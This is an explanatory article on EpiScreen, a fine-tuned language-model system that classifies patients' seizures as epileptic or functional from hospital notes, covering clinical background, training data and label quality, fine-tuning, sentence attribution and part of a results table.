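# EpiScreen: an AI system that helps neurologists tell epilepsy from functional seizures

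## Epilepsy, functional seizures and how doctors tell them apart

In October 2026 a news report described EpiScreen, an AI system that uses hospital notes to classify a patient's seizures as epileptic or functional. Functional seizures look like epileptic ones but lack their abnormal electrical activity in the brain. Researchers at the University of Minnesota built EpiScreen from large language models, which are AI models trained on large amounts of text to process and produce language. In *EpiScreen*, Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained and tested the system on 13,633 patient records from two institutions and found that neurologists diagnosed more cases correctly with its help than without it.

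### Two conditions that look alike

An epileptic seizure comes from excessive, synchronised electrical discharges in the brain, and epilepsy is the lasting tendency to have such seizures. A functional seizure can involve the same shaking, falling, staring or loss of awareness, and it is just as involuntary, but a recording of the brain's electrical activity during the event shows no epileptic discharge. Epilepsy affects 5 to 9 people in every 1,000 in high-income countries, according to Bertelli (2026), in *Understanding the Types of Epilepsy and Nonepileptic Events*. *Use of suggestive seizure manipulation methods in the investigation of patients with possible psychogenic nonepileptic seizures*, a survey for the International League Against Epilepsy, puts the prevalence of functional seizures at about 50 per 100,000. Epilepsy is therefore ten to eighteen times as common, so a doctor who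 knows nothing else about a patient with seizures is right to suspect epilepsy first.

The cause of functional seizures is not settled, but stress and trauma often play a part. In a review for the League, *Minimum requirements for the diagnosis of psychogenic nonepileptic seizures*, LaFrance, Baker and colleagues (2013) write that up to 70% of patients report earlier trauma and about three quarters are women. *Characteristics of 698 patients with dissociative seizures*, a study of British adults, found a similar proportion of women (74%) and a median age of 28 at the first seizure. LaFrance and colleagues think these group figures are of little use for diagnosing one person. Psychiatric history is also a weaker clue than it looks, because similar psychiatric conditions occur at comparable rates in people with epilepsy, as Yogarajah, Dworetzky and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beyond the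 spike*.

Functional seizures go by a confusing number of names. Doctors once used "hysteria" and "pseudoseizures", both now rejected as harmful to patients. "Psychogenic non-epileptic seizures", or PNES, replaced them and is still common in research, including the work on EpiScreen. Others write "dissociative seizures" or "non-epileptic attack disorder". A recent proposal would replace PNES with "functional/dissociative seizures". Valente and Reilly (2025), in *Functional/dissociative seizures*, welcomed it, partly because it matches the terms in both of the main diagnostic manuals, DSM-5 and ICD-11. All these names refer to the same events. "Functional neurological disorder" is a broader term that also covers functional weakness, tremor, and problems with speech or vision.

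The distinction matters because the two conditions need very different treatments. Antiseizure medication is the usual treatment for epilepsy, but it does not treat functional seizures and, LaFrance and colleagues warn, may make them worse. Psychological therapy designed for functional seizures does seem to help. One example is a form of cognitive behavioural therapy in which patients learn to relax, gradually return to situations they have been avoiding, and question the thoughts surrounding their seizures. HMP Global Learning Network's *AAN Issues Evidence-Based Guideline for Management of Functional Seizures* reports that, in a pooled analysis of seven studies, patients who had psychological treatment were 1.87 times as likely to become free of seizures (95% confidence interval 1.36 to 2.56). The reviewers rated those studies as fairly weak evidence and wrote only that the treatment "possibly"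 works, and nobody has outcome data beyond a year. According to the League's survey, even a clear explanation of the diagnosis stops the seizures in at least one patient in six.

Misdiagnosis therefore harms patients with either condition. A person with functional seizures who is misdiagnosed with epilepsy takes drugs that have side effects and no benefit, and misses therapy for functional seizures. In an emergency the harm can be worse, because doctors who mistake a long functional seizure for an epileptic one may give so much sedative that the patient needs a breathing tube. A person with epilepsy who is misdiagnosed with functional seizures may go without medication, which leaves them at risk of injury, drowning and sudden unexpected death in epilepsy.

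### The signs, and why none of them settles it

Doctors start with the patient's history and the semiology of the seizure, meaning what it looks and feels like, how long it lasts, what the eyes and limbs do, and how the person recovers. Some features point towards one diagnosis or the other, and LaFrance and colleagues reproduce a table of them from an earlier review. Across the studies in the table, 52% to 96% of patients with functional seizures closed their eyes during them, while 97% of patients with epilepsy did not. Confusion after the event points towards epilepsy. It followed 61% to 100% of epileptic seizures and was absent after 88% of functional ones.

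Many of these signs are hard to rely on at the bedside because their frequency varies so much between studies, with half the patients showing a sign in one study and nearly all showing it in another. Other signs are almost never wrong but seldom appear. Crying during the seizure, for example, occurred only in functional seizures, but in as few as 3.7% of patients. For some of the strongest results, including those for pelvic thrusting and limbs that move out of time with each other, the original researchers excluded seizures that start in the frontal lobe. Those are the epileptic seizures most likely to produce strange, thrashing movements, so excluding them makes the signs look more reliable than they are in the cases where a doctor would most want help.

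Eye closure has exceptions as well. *Bilateral ictal eye closure in focal epileptic seizures* reviewed 113 reports from patients with electrodes implanted in the brain and found nine people who closed both eyes during a total of 17 epileptic seizures. This is uncommon, but it means that closed eyes don't prove a seizure is functional.

The table lists the evidence for tongue biting and urinary incontinence as insufficient, although tongue biting is widely seen as a sign of epilepsy. In *Psychogenic nonepileptic seizures: clinical characteristics and outcome*, patients who had bitten their tongues waited longer to be diagnosed with functional seizures, perhaps because doctors had taken the bites as a sign of epilepsy.

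Duration is probably the most useful thing to ask about. LaFrance and colleagues advise doctors to consider functional seizures when convulsions usually last more than two minutes, and regard more than ten minutes as strong evidence. Eden, Karoly and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnostic screening for epilepsy, functional neurological disorder, and other paroxysmal disorders*, analysed questionnaire answers from 4,130 adults at the Mayo Clinic, an American hospital group. Of these, 3,194 had epilepsy and 214 had functional neurological disorder. Among those with functional neurological disorder, 27% reported events longer than seven minutes, compared with 11% of those with epilepsy. But 23% of the functional group reported events shorter than a minute.

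The difference is real, but it would mislead anyone who used it alone. About 58 of the 214 patients with functional neurological disorder (27%) reported very long events, compared with about 351 of the 3,194 with epilepsy (11%). Among patients who reported very long events, those with epilepsy outnumbered those with functional neurological disorder by six to one because there were so many more of them overall. The ratio would be different elsewhere, since this clinic gave the questionnaire to people whom doctors already presumed to have epilepsy. The same problem affects any sign or computer model when one diagnosis is much more common than the other.

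Much of the best evidence about signs comes from video, but a doctor in a clinic usually has only a description, and the two often disagree, which is a problem for software that reads notes. Seizures that begin during sleep are the clearest example. If a brain recording confirms that the patient was asleep, the seizure is epileptic in essentially every case in the table. But about half of patients with functional seizures say at their first appointment that some of their attacks begin during sleep, so a patient's report of this sign is poor evidence of epilepsy.

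LaFrance and colleagues consider clusters of signs more promising, though in 2013 they were unsure whether the approach would work in the clinic. EpiScreen is also based on weighing many weak clues together.

### Video-EEG and the levels of certainty

The reference test is video-EEG. An electroencephalogram, or EEG, records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. For video-EEG, the patient usually stays in a hospital monitoring unit, wearing the electrodes on camera, until a seizure happens. Specialists then compare the video with the EEG. A diagnosis of functional seizures is about as certain as it can be when the event looks like a functional seizure, the EEG shows no epileptic activity before, during or after it, and someone who knows the patient confirms that it was a typical attack.

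An ordinary EEG, taken between seizures, cannot reliably tell epilepsy from functional seizures. Many people with epilepsy have a normal EEG, and an abnormal result does not rule out functional seizures.

Video-EEG is hard to get. Zhou and colleagues report that a single admission in the United States costs more than $15,000, that monitoring lasts one to five days, and that the typical wait is 8 to 12 weeks, based on the University of Minnesota's hospitals. The patient also has to have a seizure during the recording. *Prospective multicenter cohort study of possible psychogenic nonepileptic seizure cases* notes that this usually requires having seizures at least once a week, so patients diagnosed from a recorded seizure are unrepresentative even in rich countries. In poorer countries, many patients have no access to a monitoring unit.

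For this reason the League's task force, LaFrance and colleagues, set out four levels of diagnostic certainty rather than requiring video-EEG for every diagnosis. All four levels require a history consistent with functional seizures.

| Level | Who has observed a seizure | What the EEG shows |
|---|---|---|
| Possible | The patient or a witness describes it | No epileptic activity between seizures |
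| Probable | A clinician has seen it, in person or on video | No epileptic activity between seizures |
| Clinically established | A clinician experienced with seizures has seen it, in person or on video | No epileptic activity during a typical seizure, recorded without video |
| Documented | A clinician experienced with seizures has seen it on video-EEG | No epileptic activity before, during or after the seizure |

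Even a diagnosis at the top level can be wrong. Muscle activity can obscure the recording, and some epileptic seizures produce no change that scalp electrodes can detect, particularly small ones that leave the person aware and some that start in the frontal lobe. Duarte, Pirnia and colleagues (2025), in *Ictal Observation of Positive Signs of Functional (Nonepileptic) Seizures was Necessary to Avoid Misdiagnosis*, followed 549 patients in Pittsburgh who were first diagnosed with functional seizures. Doctors later doubted that diagnosis in 89 of them (16%), 20 of whom turned out to have epilepsy. In all 89, the original diagnosis was based on a seizure with no epileptic activity on the EEG but also no positive sign of a functional seizure, such as forcibly closed eyes. Doctors did not come to doubt the diagnosis in any patient who had shown a positive sign. Duarte and colleagues want the League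 to revise its levels accordingly. The result also matters for testing diagnostic tools, because a tool's score is only as reliable as the reference diagnosis that researchers treat as true.

### Years of delay

The correct diagnosis usually comes late. *Quantifying the impact of a computer-aided diagnostic score on the clinical diagnosis* (Kerr, McFarlane and colleagues, 2026) reports an average of 8.6 years from first seizure to accurate diagnosis. The median is 3 years, and a minority of patients who waited much longer raise the average. In the meantime, 80% took antiseizure medication for presumed epilepsy. A wait of 8 to 12 weeks for video-EEG accounts for little of the delay, most of which passes before anyone orders the test.

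This may be partly because the wrong treatment can appear to work. LaFrance and colleagues report that about 40% of patients with functional seizures show a partial or temporary response to antiseizure drugs. When the seizures return, a doctor who is confident that the patient has epilepsy tends to add a second drug, and eventually the patient appears to have drug-resistant epilepsy. Zhou and colleagues cite estimates that 20% to 30% of patients referred to specialist centres for drug-resistant epilepsy actually have functional seizures. Practical Neurology's *Epilepsy Essentials* (2026) describes a study in which doctors re-examined 122 patients with supposedly drug-resistant epilepsy and found that 57 had non-epileptic events.

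It is less certain whether the delay itself makes people worse. Kerr and colleagues cite studies in which patients with a longer delay did less well afterwards, but other studies conflict with these. *Psychogenic nonepileptic seizures: clinical characteristics and outcome* found a median delay of more than five years in patients whose seizures continued and less than two in those whose seizures stopped, but delay did not predict the outcome once the researchers allowed for other factors. Even if delay does not worsen the outcome, years of unnecessary medication are harmful enough to justify earlier diagnosis.

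### What the American guideline advises

The American Academy of Neurology, the main professional body for US neurologists, released its first guideline on functional seizures in December 2025, and the journal *Neurology* published it in 2026. According to the Academy's *Management of Functional Seizures* (2025), four other societies endorsed it, including the American Epilepsy Society. The Academy wants doctors to consider functional seizures early, rather than only after other explanations have failed. *AAN Publishes First-Ever Guideline for Functional Seizure Care Management* (Meglio, 2026) summarizes the main steps. Doctors should take a detailed history from the patient and witnesses, ask for smartphone videos of typical attacks, and use video-EEG if they still can't tell whether the patient has epilepsy or functional seizures. Where video-EEG isn't feasible, the Academy accepts a graded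 diagnosis based on the available evidence.

It also warns against relying on blood tests alone. For example, figures collected by LaFrance and colleagues show that the hormone prolactin rises after 88% of generalised convulsive epileptic seizures, but after only 12% of the small focal seizures that leave a person aware. Fainting can also raise prolactin.

Under the AAN guidelines, doctors should not start antiseizure drugs or benzodiazepines (sedatives such as diazepam) for functional seizures alone, and should taper them off in patients who have no other reason to take them. *The AAN Publishes New Guidelines on Diagnosing and Managing Functional Seizures* (2025), a summary in Practical Neurology, briefly mentions that better diagnostic tools, including AI and wearable devices, may help to identify functional seizures in the future.

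### Patients with both conditions, or with neither

Some patients have both epilepsy and functional seizures, though estimates of how many vary a good deal. LaFrance and colleagues give about 10% of people with functional seizures, rising to 30% among those who also have an intellectual disability. Benjamin Tolchin, the guideline's lead author, told Meglio (2026), in *NeuroVoices*, that systematic reviews suggest 20% to 22%. The estimates probably differ because researchers vary in how strictly they define epilepsy and which clinics they study. Patients' own accounts overstate the overlap. Of the 698 British adults, 27% reported an earlier diagnosis of epilepsy, but clinicians judged nearly half of those diagnoses mistaken. When a patient does have both, the doctor has to work out which attacks are epileptic, because epilepsy medication will help only with those.

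Other patients have neither epilepsy nor functional seizures. Fainting is among the most common mimics, and Bertelli's list also includes migraine with aura, brief interruptions of the brain's blood supply, sleep disorders, movement disorders and metabolic disturbances. A faint can look epileptic because the limbs may jerk, and a functional seizure in which the person drops and lies still with closed eyes looks much like a faint. The length of the event helps distinguish them. In the Mayo Clinic study, 27% of people who fainted reported events of only a few seconds, compared with 9% of people with epilepsy and 1% of those with functional neurological disorder. When fainting is a serious possibility, the Academy recommends monitoring the heart or testing the patient on a tilting table. Some faints come from dangerous heart conditions, and three of the 89 doubtful diagnoses in Pittsburgh turned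 out to be heart problems.

### How to score a diagnosis

Research on diagnostic tools uses a few measures that are easier to follow with an invented example. Suppose 100 patients come to a clinic, 80 with epilepsy and 20 with functional seizures, and a computer model labels each of them.

| | Model labels "epilepsy" | Model labels "functional" |
|---|---|---|
| 80 patients with epilepsy | 76 | 4 |
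| 20 patients with functional seizures | 10 | 10 |

Accuracy is the share of all patients with the right label: 76 plus 10 out of 100, or 86%. Sensitivity is the share of epilepsy patients whom the model finds, 76 of 80, or 95%. Specificity is the share of patients with functional seizures whom it correctly labels as functional, 10 of 20, or 50%. The 4 epilepsy patients with the label "functional" are false negatives, and the 10 patients with functional seizures and the label "epilepsy" are false positives. (Research on the signs of functional seizures often turns this round and counts functional seizures as the positive finding.)

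The invented model's accuracy of 86% is only six points higher than that of a clinic that diagnosed every patient with epilepsy, which would be right 80 times out of 100. This always-epilepsy baseline equals the share of epilepsy patients in the sample. Accuracy alone doesn't show that the model misses half of the functional seizures, or that 4 of the 14 people it labels as having functional seizures actually have epilepsy.

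The remaining measure, AUC ("area under the curve"), doesn't depend on the proportion of patients with each condition. Most models produce a score for each patient, and someone then picks a cut-off above which the label is "epilepsy". AUC doesn't depend on that cut-off either. It is the chance that a randomly chosen epilepsy patient gets a higher epilepsy score than a randomly chosen patient with functional seizures. With 80 epilepsy patients and 20 patients with functional seizures, there are 1,600 such pairs, and an AUC of 0.9 means that the model puts 1,440 of them in the right order. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Calling everyone epileptic is 80% accurate in this clinic but also gives an AUC of 0.5, because every patient has the same score and each tie counts as half. A model can also rank patients well but mislabel many of them if the cut-off is too high or too low.

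## How EpiScreen was built and trained

EpiScreen came mainly from researchers who work on medical data. Six of the preprint's eight authors belong to the University of Minnesota's Division of Computational Health Sciences, and only one, Zhiyi Sha, works in the university's neurology department. Shuang Zhou developed the model and Rui Zhang oversaw the project. The US National Institutes of Health paid for much of the work through grants from its bodies for cancer, ageing and complementary medicine, and a University of Minnesota research centre also supported it. Zhou and colleagues posted the preprint in March 2026, and a journal article had appeared by the time of the October news report.

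### The patients and their notes

The records came from two hospitals. The first set comes from MIMIC-IV, a research database with the de-identified records of about 300,000 people treated at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston between 2008 and 2019. Other researchers can use it if they sign a data agreement. The second set, the UMN cohort, comes from the University of Minnesota Medical Center and covers 2011 to 2024. Privacy rules prevent the team from sharing those notes, so outsiders can repeat only the work on the Boston records.

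| | MIMIC-IV (Boston) | UMN (Minnesota) |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 3,451 | 10,182 |
| With epilepsy | 2,651 (77%) | 8,011 (79%) |
| With functional seizures | 800 (23%) | 2,171 (21%) |
| Average age | 52.0 | 49.6 |
| Men | 53.1% | 51.0% |
| Average length of notes | 1,199 words | 970 words |

Men make up slightly more than half of both cohorts, which is a little odd because about three quarters of people with functional seizures are women. If that proportion held at these hospitals, men would have to make up 62% of the epilepsy patients in Boston and 58% in Minnesota, which is more than one would expect. Either both hospitals had unusually many men with epilepsy, or their patients with a functional diagnosis differ from those that specialist clinics describe. The preprint's table doesn't show which, because it gives sex only for each cohort as a whole.

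Zhou and colleagues randomly split each cohort 7:1:2 for training, validation (checking a model during development) and testing, and kept the same mix of the two conditions in each part. That gives about 2,400 patients for training and 690 for testing in Boston, and about 7,100 and 2,040 in Minnesota.

### From hospital codes to two labels

Nobody diagnosed these patients afresh for the study. Zhou and colleagues took the hospitals' own diagnoses as true and prepared the data in four steps:

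1. They searched each hospital's diagnosis table for the ICD codes for epilepsy and functional seizures. (ICD codes are the standard codes with which hospitals record diagnoses.)
2. They read the discharge summaries, which doctors write when a patient leaves hospital, and kept a case only if the main diagnosis matched one of those codes.
3. They removed patients who had codes for both conditions.
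4. They edited the notes to reflect the time before the diagnosis.

They then merged the detailed codes into two labels, epilepsy and PNES. In Minnesota the selection took them from 32,660 patients to 10,182.

Reading the summaries was useful because a code alone can mislead. For instance, a doctor may enter an epilepsy code for someone who only needs testing for epilepsy. But none of the four steps depends on how the doctors reached their diagnosis. Some patients probably had video-EEG, while others may have been diagnosed from a history, a routine EEG and a neurologist's judgement. A functional label in these data could therefore mean anything from "possible" to "documented" on the League's scale of certainty. Kerr and colleagues were stricter when they assembled 117 cases to test an earlier diagnostic score, taking only patients with a seizure captured on video-EEG. They also included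 people with both conditions and people with other seizure-like events.

This limits what a test of EpiScreen can measure. Suppose 100 patients leave hospital with a diagnosis of epilepsy, but 10 of them have functional seizures. A flawless model would classify those 10 as having functional seizures, and the researchers would count 10 errors, while a model that had learned to copy the doctors' mistakes would score 100 out of 100.

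Most of the mistakes are probably functional seizures labelled as epilepsy. Functional seizures often go unrecognised for years, and a patient admitted to hospital during that time could easily have been discharged with epilepsy as the main diagnosis. EpiScreen is meant to help identify these patients, but its training data would count them as having epilepsy. Their number is hard to estimate, though a main diagnosis after a hospital stay should be more reliable than a code from a single clinic visit.

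Removing patients with both codes makes the labels cleaner and the task easier. Some of those patients really do have both conditions, while others have only functional seizures and an epilepsy code left over from an earlier misdiagnosis. *The prevalence of comorbidities in people with psychogenic non-epileptic seizures (2013–2023)* suggests that such codes are common. It covers 25,858 people from a network of more than 80 healthcare organisations. In the five years before their first diagnosis of functional seizures, over half had visits with a code for a mood disorder, an anxiety disorder or epilepsy, though the figure doesn't separate the three. Zhou and colleagues don't make clear whether they checked each patient's whole record for a second code or only one admission. Checking the whole record may have excluded many patients who had once been misdiagnosed, while checking one admission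 would have excluded far fewer.

The cohorts also leave out people with neither condition, such as those who had fainted. Comparing only clear cases of two conditions usually makes a diagnostic tool look more accurate than it would be in a real clinic, where many patients are harder to diagnose.

### Traces of the diagnosis in the notes

The fourth step, editing the notes, probably matters most. Doctors write a discharge summary after reaching a diagnosis, and they normally state it there. If the diagnosis stayed in the notes, a model could score well just by finding it. Researchers call this problem leakage, meaning that the model's input contains information about the answer it is supposed to work out.

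Zhou and colleagues write that they processed the notes to reflect "timepoints preceding diagnosis", and give the details in a supplementary note. Subtler traces of a diagnosis are much harder to remove than a line headed "discharge diagnosis". A doctor who has settled on epilepsy may start an antiseizure drug, and may write "aura" where a colleague with doubts would write "warning feeling". A doctor who has settled on functional seizures may go into the patient's psychiatric history at more length. The notes also differ slightly in length. In Minnesota, they averaged 1,045 words for patients with functional seizures and 950 for those with epilepsy. That gap is far too small to sort patients by, since notes within each group vary by hundreds of words, but it shows that doctors document the two conditions differently.

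The team designed EpiScreen for patients who have been referred to a neurologist and are waiting for video-EEG. The result of an earlier routine EEG is therefore fair evidence, but a video-EEG report is not, because EpiScreen is meant to be used before that test.

The preprint's main text quotes the notes of only one patient, and she is an awkward example because her notes clearly go well beyond a first appointment. They contain two EEG findings, one from a routine recording and one from a recording of unstated type. They also describe a series of events closely, including one that began during sleep with 30 seconds of arm-shaking. Hospital staff could have written that description after watching her, perhaps on a monitoring unit. However, the published sentences don't prove that video-EEG results remained in the notes after editing.

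Zhou and colleagues argue that EpiScreen learned real clinical content. Their best evidence is that models trained on notes from one hospital still performed well on notes from the other, although doctors in different places use different terms and record different amounts of detail. A model that relied on local habits, such as a stock phrase in a Boston template, should have failed on the Minnesota notes.

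This is good evidence that the models don't rely on local quirks, but weaker evidence against leakage, because a new prescription for an antiseizure drug would reveal the diagnosis in either city. Surprisingly, models trained only on Boston notes ranked the Minnesota patients more accurately than the Boston ones. The Minnesota notes are easier to classify, perhaps because the diagnoses are cleaner or the histories fuller, but perhaps because more clues to the diagnosis remain in the text.

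One way to find out would be to delete every sentence about EEG results and treatment and see how much the accuracy falls. Another would be to use only notes written before anyone ordered video-EEG. The preprint's robustness tests vary the amount of training data, the ratio of the two conditions and the size of the model, but not the content of the notes.

### Fine-tuning four open models

Zhou and colleagues started from four open language models. Anyone can download an open model, so a hospital could run it on its own computers without sending patients' notes to an outside company. Qwen-2.5-32B, DeepSeek-R1-32B and Llama-3.3-70B are general models, while Med42-70B is specialised for medicine. The number at the end of each name is the model's size in billions of parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine its output. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so they are old by the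 standards of late 2026.

The team trained one version of each model on the Boston notes and another on the Minnesota notes. "EpiScreen" therefore refers to eight main models, and its results depend on which one the researchers used.

EpiScreen was trained by instruction fine-tuning. Each training example contained a patient's notes, an instruction to give the diagnosis, and the correct answer. The model assigns a probability to the correct answer, and the training software measures the error as the negative logarithm of that probability, called cross-entropy loss. If a patient has epilepsy and the model gives "Epilepsy" a probability of 0.6, the error is −ln(0.6), or about 0.51. With a probability of 0.9 it would be 0.11, and with 0.1 it would be 2.30, so confident mistakes produce the largest errors. After each example, the software adjusts the model slightly to reduce the error.

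Adjusting all the parameters of such a large model takes a lot of memory, so the team used QLoRA (quantized low-rank adaptation), which needs less.

Quantizing the original model means storing its parameters less precisely. Each parameter normally takes up 16 bits, so 70 billion parameters fill about 140 gigabytes. At 4 bits they fill about 35 gigabytes, which fits on one of the four 80-gigabyte graphics processors that the team used. Four bits can represent only 16 values. The team chose a format, NF4, that places those values closest together near zero, where most parameters lie, to keep the rounding errors small.

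"Low-rank adaptation" means leaving those rounded parameters fixed and training a small set of new ones beside them. Most of a language model's parameters sit in large grids of numbers, or matrices. Take a grid W with 8,000 rows and 8,000 columns, which makes 64 million numbers. Training adds a correction to it:

new grid = W + (α / r) × B × A

Here B is a grid with 8,000 rows and r columns, and A is a grid with r rows and 8,000 columns. Multiplying B by A gives a grid of corrections the same size as W. Zhou and colleagues set r, the rank, to 16, so B and A together contain 256,000 numbers, or 0.4% of the 64 million in W. A correction built from so few numbers can change W only in limited ways, but that is often enough to teach a model a single task.

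| Setting | Value | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Storage of the original model | 4-bit NF4 | Cuts memory to about a quarter |
| Rank (r) | 16 | Sets the size of the added grids |
| Alpha (α) | 32 | Sets the strength of the correction, here multiplied by 32/16 = 2 |
| Dropout | 0.05 | Switches off a random 5% of the inputs to the added grids during training, to discourage memorising |
| Epochs | 3 | The model goes through every training note three times |
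| Batch size | 1 | Notes processed at a time |
| Learning rate | 0.0005 | Sets the size of each adjustment; it rises briefly, then falls along a cosine curve |
| Maximum length | 4,096 tokens | Limits the text per patient; a token is a word or part of one |

An average note of about 1,200 words fits easily within the maximum length, so the model can usually process a whole note at once. The team did not tune these settings further. Other values might have given better results, but not tuning also lowers the risk of choosing settings that happen to suit the test patients.

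### From two scores to a probability

A language model produces text by giving a raw score to every token it might write next. Zhou and colleagues prompted EpiScreen to answer either "Epilepsy" or "PNES", and took the scores for those two answers only. They then converted them into probabilities with a standard formula called softmax:

probability of epilepsy = e^(epilepsy score) / (e^(epilepsy score) + e^(PNES score))

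Suppose the raw scores are 5 for epilepsy and 3 for PNES. Since e⁵ is about 148.4 and e³ about 20.1, the probability of epilepsy is 148.4 / 168.5, or 88%, and the probability of functional seizures is the remaining 12%. Only the gap between the scores matters. Scores of 12 and 10 would also give 88%, and equal scores would give 50%. (The team used the logarithm of this formula, which is easier for computers to handle and leads to the same probabilities.)

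The two probabilities always add up to 100%, so EpiScreen cannot indicate "neither" or "both". A patient who had only fainted, or who had both conditions, would still get a probability of epilepsy.

The 88% would mean that 88 of every 100 patients with that score have epilepsy only if the model's probabilities matched real frequencies, a property called calibration. AUC and accuracy, the preprint's performance measures, don't test for this. Even a model calibrated on the Boston data would give wrong probabilities in a clinic with a different mix of patients. The Boston data had 3.3 patients with epilepsy for each one with functional seizures. A probability of 88% corresponds to odds of 7.4 to 1, so the notes multiplied the odds by about 2.2. In a clinic where the two conditions were equally common, the same notes would give odds of about 2.2 to 1, or a probability of 69%.

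### How much each sentence counts

Zhou and colleagues used integrated gradients to show doctors what EpiScreen's probability is based on. This method divides a model's prediction among the parts of its input. They applied it to whole sentences because a word such as "shaking" means little without its context.

The software splits the notes into sentences and uses the language model to turn each one into a list of numbers. It then moves from a version of the notes that contains no information towards the real version, measuring along the way how strongly the prediction responds to a small change in each sentence. A sentence's score is the sum of those responses over the whole path.

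An invented example with two sentences shows why the path is useful. Let *a* stand for a sentence about jerking on one side of the body and *b* for one about an old head injury, where 0 means absent and 1 means fully present. Suppose the model's probability of epilepsy is 0.5 + 0.3*a* + 0.1*ab*, so the head injury matters only if the jerking is also present. Adding both sentences raises the probability by 0.4, from 0.5 to 0.9. Deleting only the jerking sentence would lower it by 0.4, and deleting only the injury sentence would lower it by 0.1. These drops add up to 0.5, more than the original rise, because both include the joint effect. Integrated gradients splits the joint effect evenly, assigning 0.35 to the jerking and 0.05 to the injury, which add up to 0.4.

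To see which kinds of information mattered across many patients, neurologists drew up 11 categories. These include the patient's background, psychiatric traits, other illnesses, test results, and what happens before, during and after a seizure. A language model, Llama-3.3-70B, assigned the sentences to categories. For each patient's notes, the team took the *k* sentences with the highest scores and calculated an accumulated score for each category *c*:

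A(c) = (1/k) × Σ IG(i) × 1(i ∈ c), for i = 1 to k

IG(i) is the integrated-gradients score of the *i*-th ranked sentence. The term 1(i ∈ c) is 1 if that sentence belongs to category *c* and 0 if it doesn't. The formula adds up the scores of the top sentences in a category and divides by *k*, which was 10 in the published results.

### A patient with a 45-minute event

The preprint lists the top ten sentences for a woman in the Boston data, as an example of how EpiScreen detects epilepsy. Applying the formula to them gives the last column below.

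| Category | What the sentences describe | Scores | Accumulated score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seizure semiology | A 45-minute event with movements of the left eye and arm; events with shaking arms, one of them out of sleep; an aura, then extended arms and loss of consciousness | 0.946, 0.932, 0.795 | 0.267 |
| Diagnostic testing | Two EEGs with slowed activity | 0.878, 0.831 | 0.171 |
| Medical comorbidity | Disease of the brain's small blood vessels; fluent speech with reduced melody | 0.851, 0.818 | 0.167 |
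| Pre-event features | Headaches, often followed by an aura | 0.930 | 0.093 |
| Event temporal pattern | Nearly ten events in one day | 0.894 | 0.089 |
| Demographics and background | A childhood fall from a horse, with a head injury | 0.783 | 0.078 |

For semiology, the total is (0.946 + 0.932 + 0.795) / 10 = 0.267. All ten scores lie between 0.78 and 0.95, so a category's total depends mostly on how many of the top ten sentences Llama-3.3-70B assigned to it. The sentence about fluent speech describes an examination finding, so it fits poorly under comorbidity. Moving it to diagnostic testing would raise that category's total from 0.171 to 0.253, nearly level with semiology, and halve the total for comorbidity.

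The ten scores add up to 8.66, but a probability can't change by more than 1, so they can't be shares of a change in the probability of epilepsy. The team must have rescaled them or measured effects on something else, such as the model's raw score, so the scores are best read as a ranking.

Zhou and colleagues see the first sentence as typical of epilepsy because the movements were prolonged, stereotyped and confined to one side. One-sided movements fit a focal epileptic seizure, which begins in one part of the brain and can last a long time in an emergency. But very long events are also a sign of functional seizures, and this one lasted 45 minutes. The sentence therefore contains clues to both diagnoses, and we can't tell from a single score which clue affected the model's output. EpiScreen may have given most weight to the left arm and little to the duration, as a neurologist might. It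 may also have learned, wrongly, that long events suggest epilepsy.

The sentence about headaches has a similar problem. Zhou and colleagues discuss its first half, that a headache often comes before the aura, and find this consistent with the warning phase of a seizure. According to the second half, the woman has no event if the headache is treated. This would be unexpected for an epileptic seizure, although it doesn't rule one out.

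Some high-scoring sentences may not have pushed EpiScreen towards epilepsy. Zhou and colleagues call a sentence more influential if it changes the prediction more, but they don't specify whether the scores keep the direction of the change. If the scores reflect only the size of the change, the 45-minute event could have ranked first even if it counted against epilepsy.

Across whole cohorts, the results depend less on seizures than this example suggests. Among Boston patients whom EpiScreen classified as having epilepsy, the most influential categories were other illnesses, such as migraine and stroke, and test results, such as a normal EEG. Both had a median accumulated score above 0.2. In Minnesota, the patient's background and psychiatric history also ranked at the top when the team ranked categories by the upper quarter of their scores. Zhou and colleagues take this as a sign that EpiScreen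 combines many kinds of evidence, much as neurologists do. That is reasonable, since a stroke makes epilepsy more likely. But a model that relies on strokes will help least with a young patient who has no other illness, and the influence of test results again raises the question of what the editing left in.

A sentence can influence a model for a bad reason. Dani, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for diagnostic reasoning from unstructured clinical narratives*, tested eight language models, including a version of Med42, on descriptions of seizures and found that some correct answers rested on invented facts and flawed reasoning. EpiScreen gives a label without any written reasoning for a doctor to check. The highlighted sentences are real ones from the patient's notes and show the doctor where to look, but to learn how they affect EpiScreen's prediction,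 researchers would have to change the notes and run the model again. An easy first test would be to replace "45 minutes" with "45 seconds", which ought to raise the probability of epilepsy.

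## How accurately EpiScreen sorted records from two hospitals

Zhou and colleagues tested each model on patients from its own hospital and then on patients from the other. The Boston test set has about 690 patients, including 160 with functional seizures, and the Minnesota set has about 2,036, including 434 with functional seizures. Diagnosing every patient with epilepsy would be correct for 76.8% of patients in Boston and 78.7% in Minnesota, so a model with 80% accuracy would be barely better than giving everyone that diagnosis.

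### Patients from the same hospital

Zhou and colleagues compared EpiScreen with three older methods. The first two were BERT, a small language model from 2018, and ClinicalBERT, a version of BERT adapted to medical notes. Both can process only 512 tokens at a time, so the team split longer notes into pieces and averaged the results. The third was the Functional Seizures Likelihood Score (FSLS), a statistical score based on a patient's history. The team rebuilt the FSLS from their own records, so their version's results may not match the original's. They also tested the four open models without fine-tuning, using the same instruction as EpiScreen.

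| Method | Boston AUC | Boston accuracy | Minnesota AUC | Minnesota accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calling everyone epileptic | 0.500 | 76.8% | 0.500 | 78.7% |
| FSLS (rebuilt) | 0.695 | 65.6% | 0.944 | 79.0% |
| BERT | 0.756 | 77.3% | 0.952 | 91.9% |
| ClinicalBERT | 0.769 | 76.0% | 0.960 | 88.9% |
| Qwen, not fine-tuned | 0.789 | 74.5% | 0.900 | 88.2% |
| DeepSeek, not fine-tuned | 0.748 | 76.8% | 0.848 | 78.7% |
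| Llama, not fine-tuned | 0.813 | 64.5% | 0.894 | 86.7% |
| Med42, not fine-tuned | 0.787 | 78.6% | 0.885 | 83.6% |
| EpiScreen (Qwen) | 0.887 | 83.5% | 0.992 | 96.7% |
| EpiScreen (DeepSeek) | 0.882 | 82.5% | 0.992 | 96.1% |
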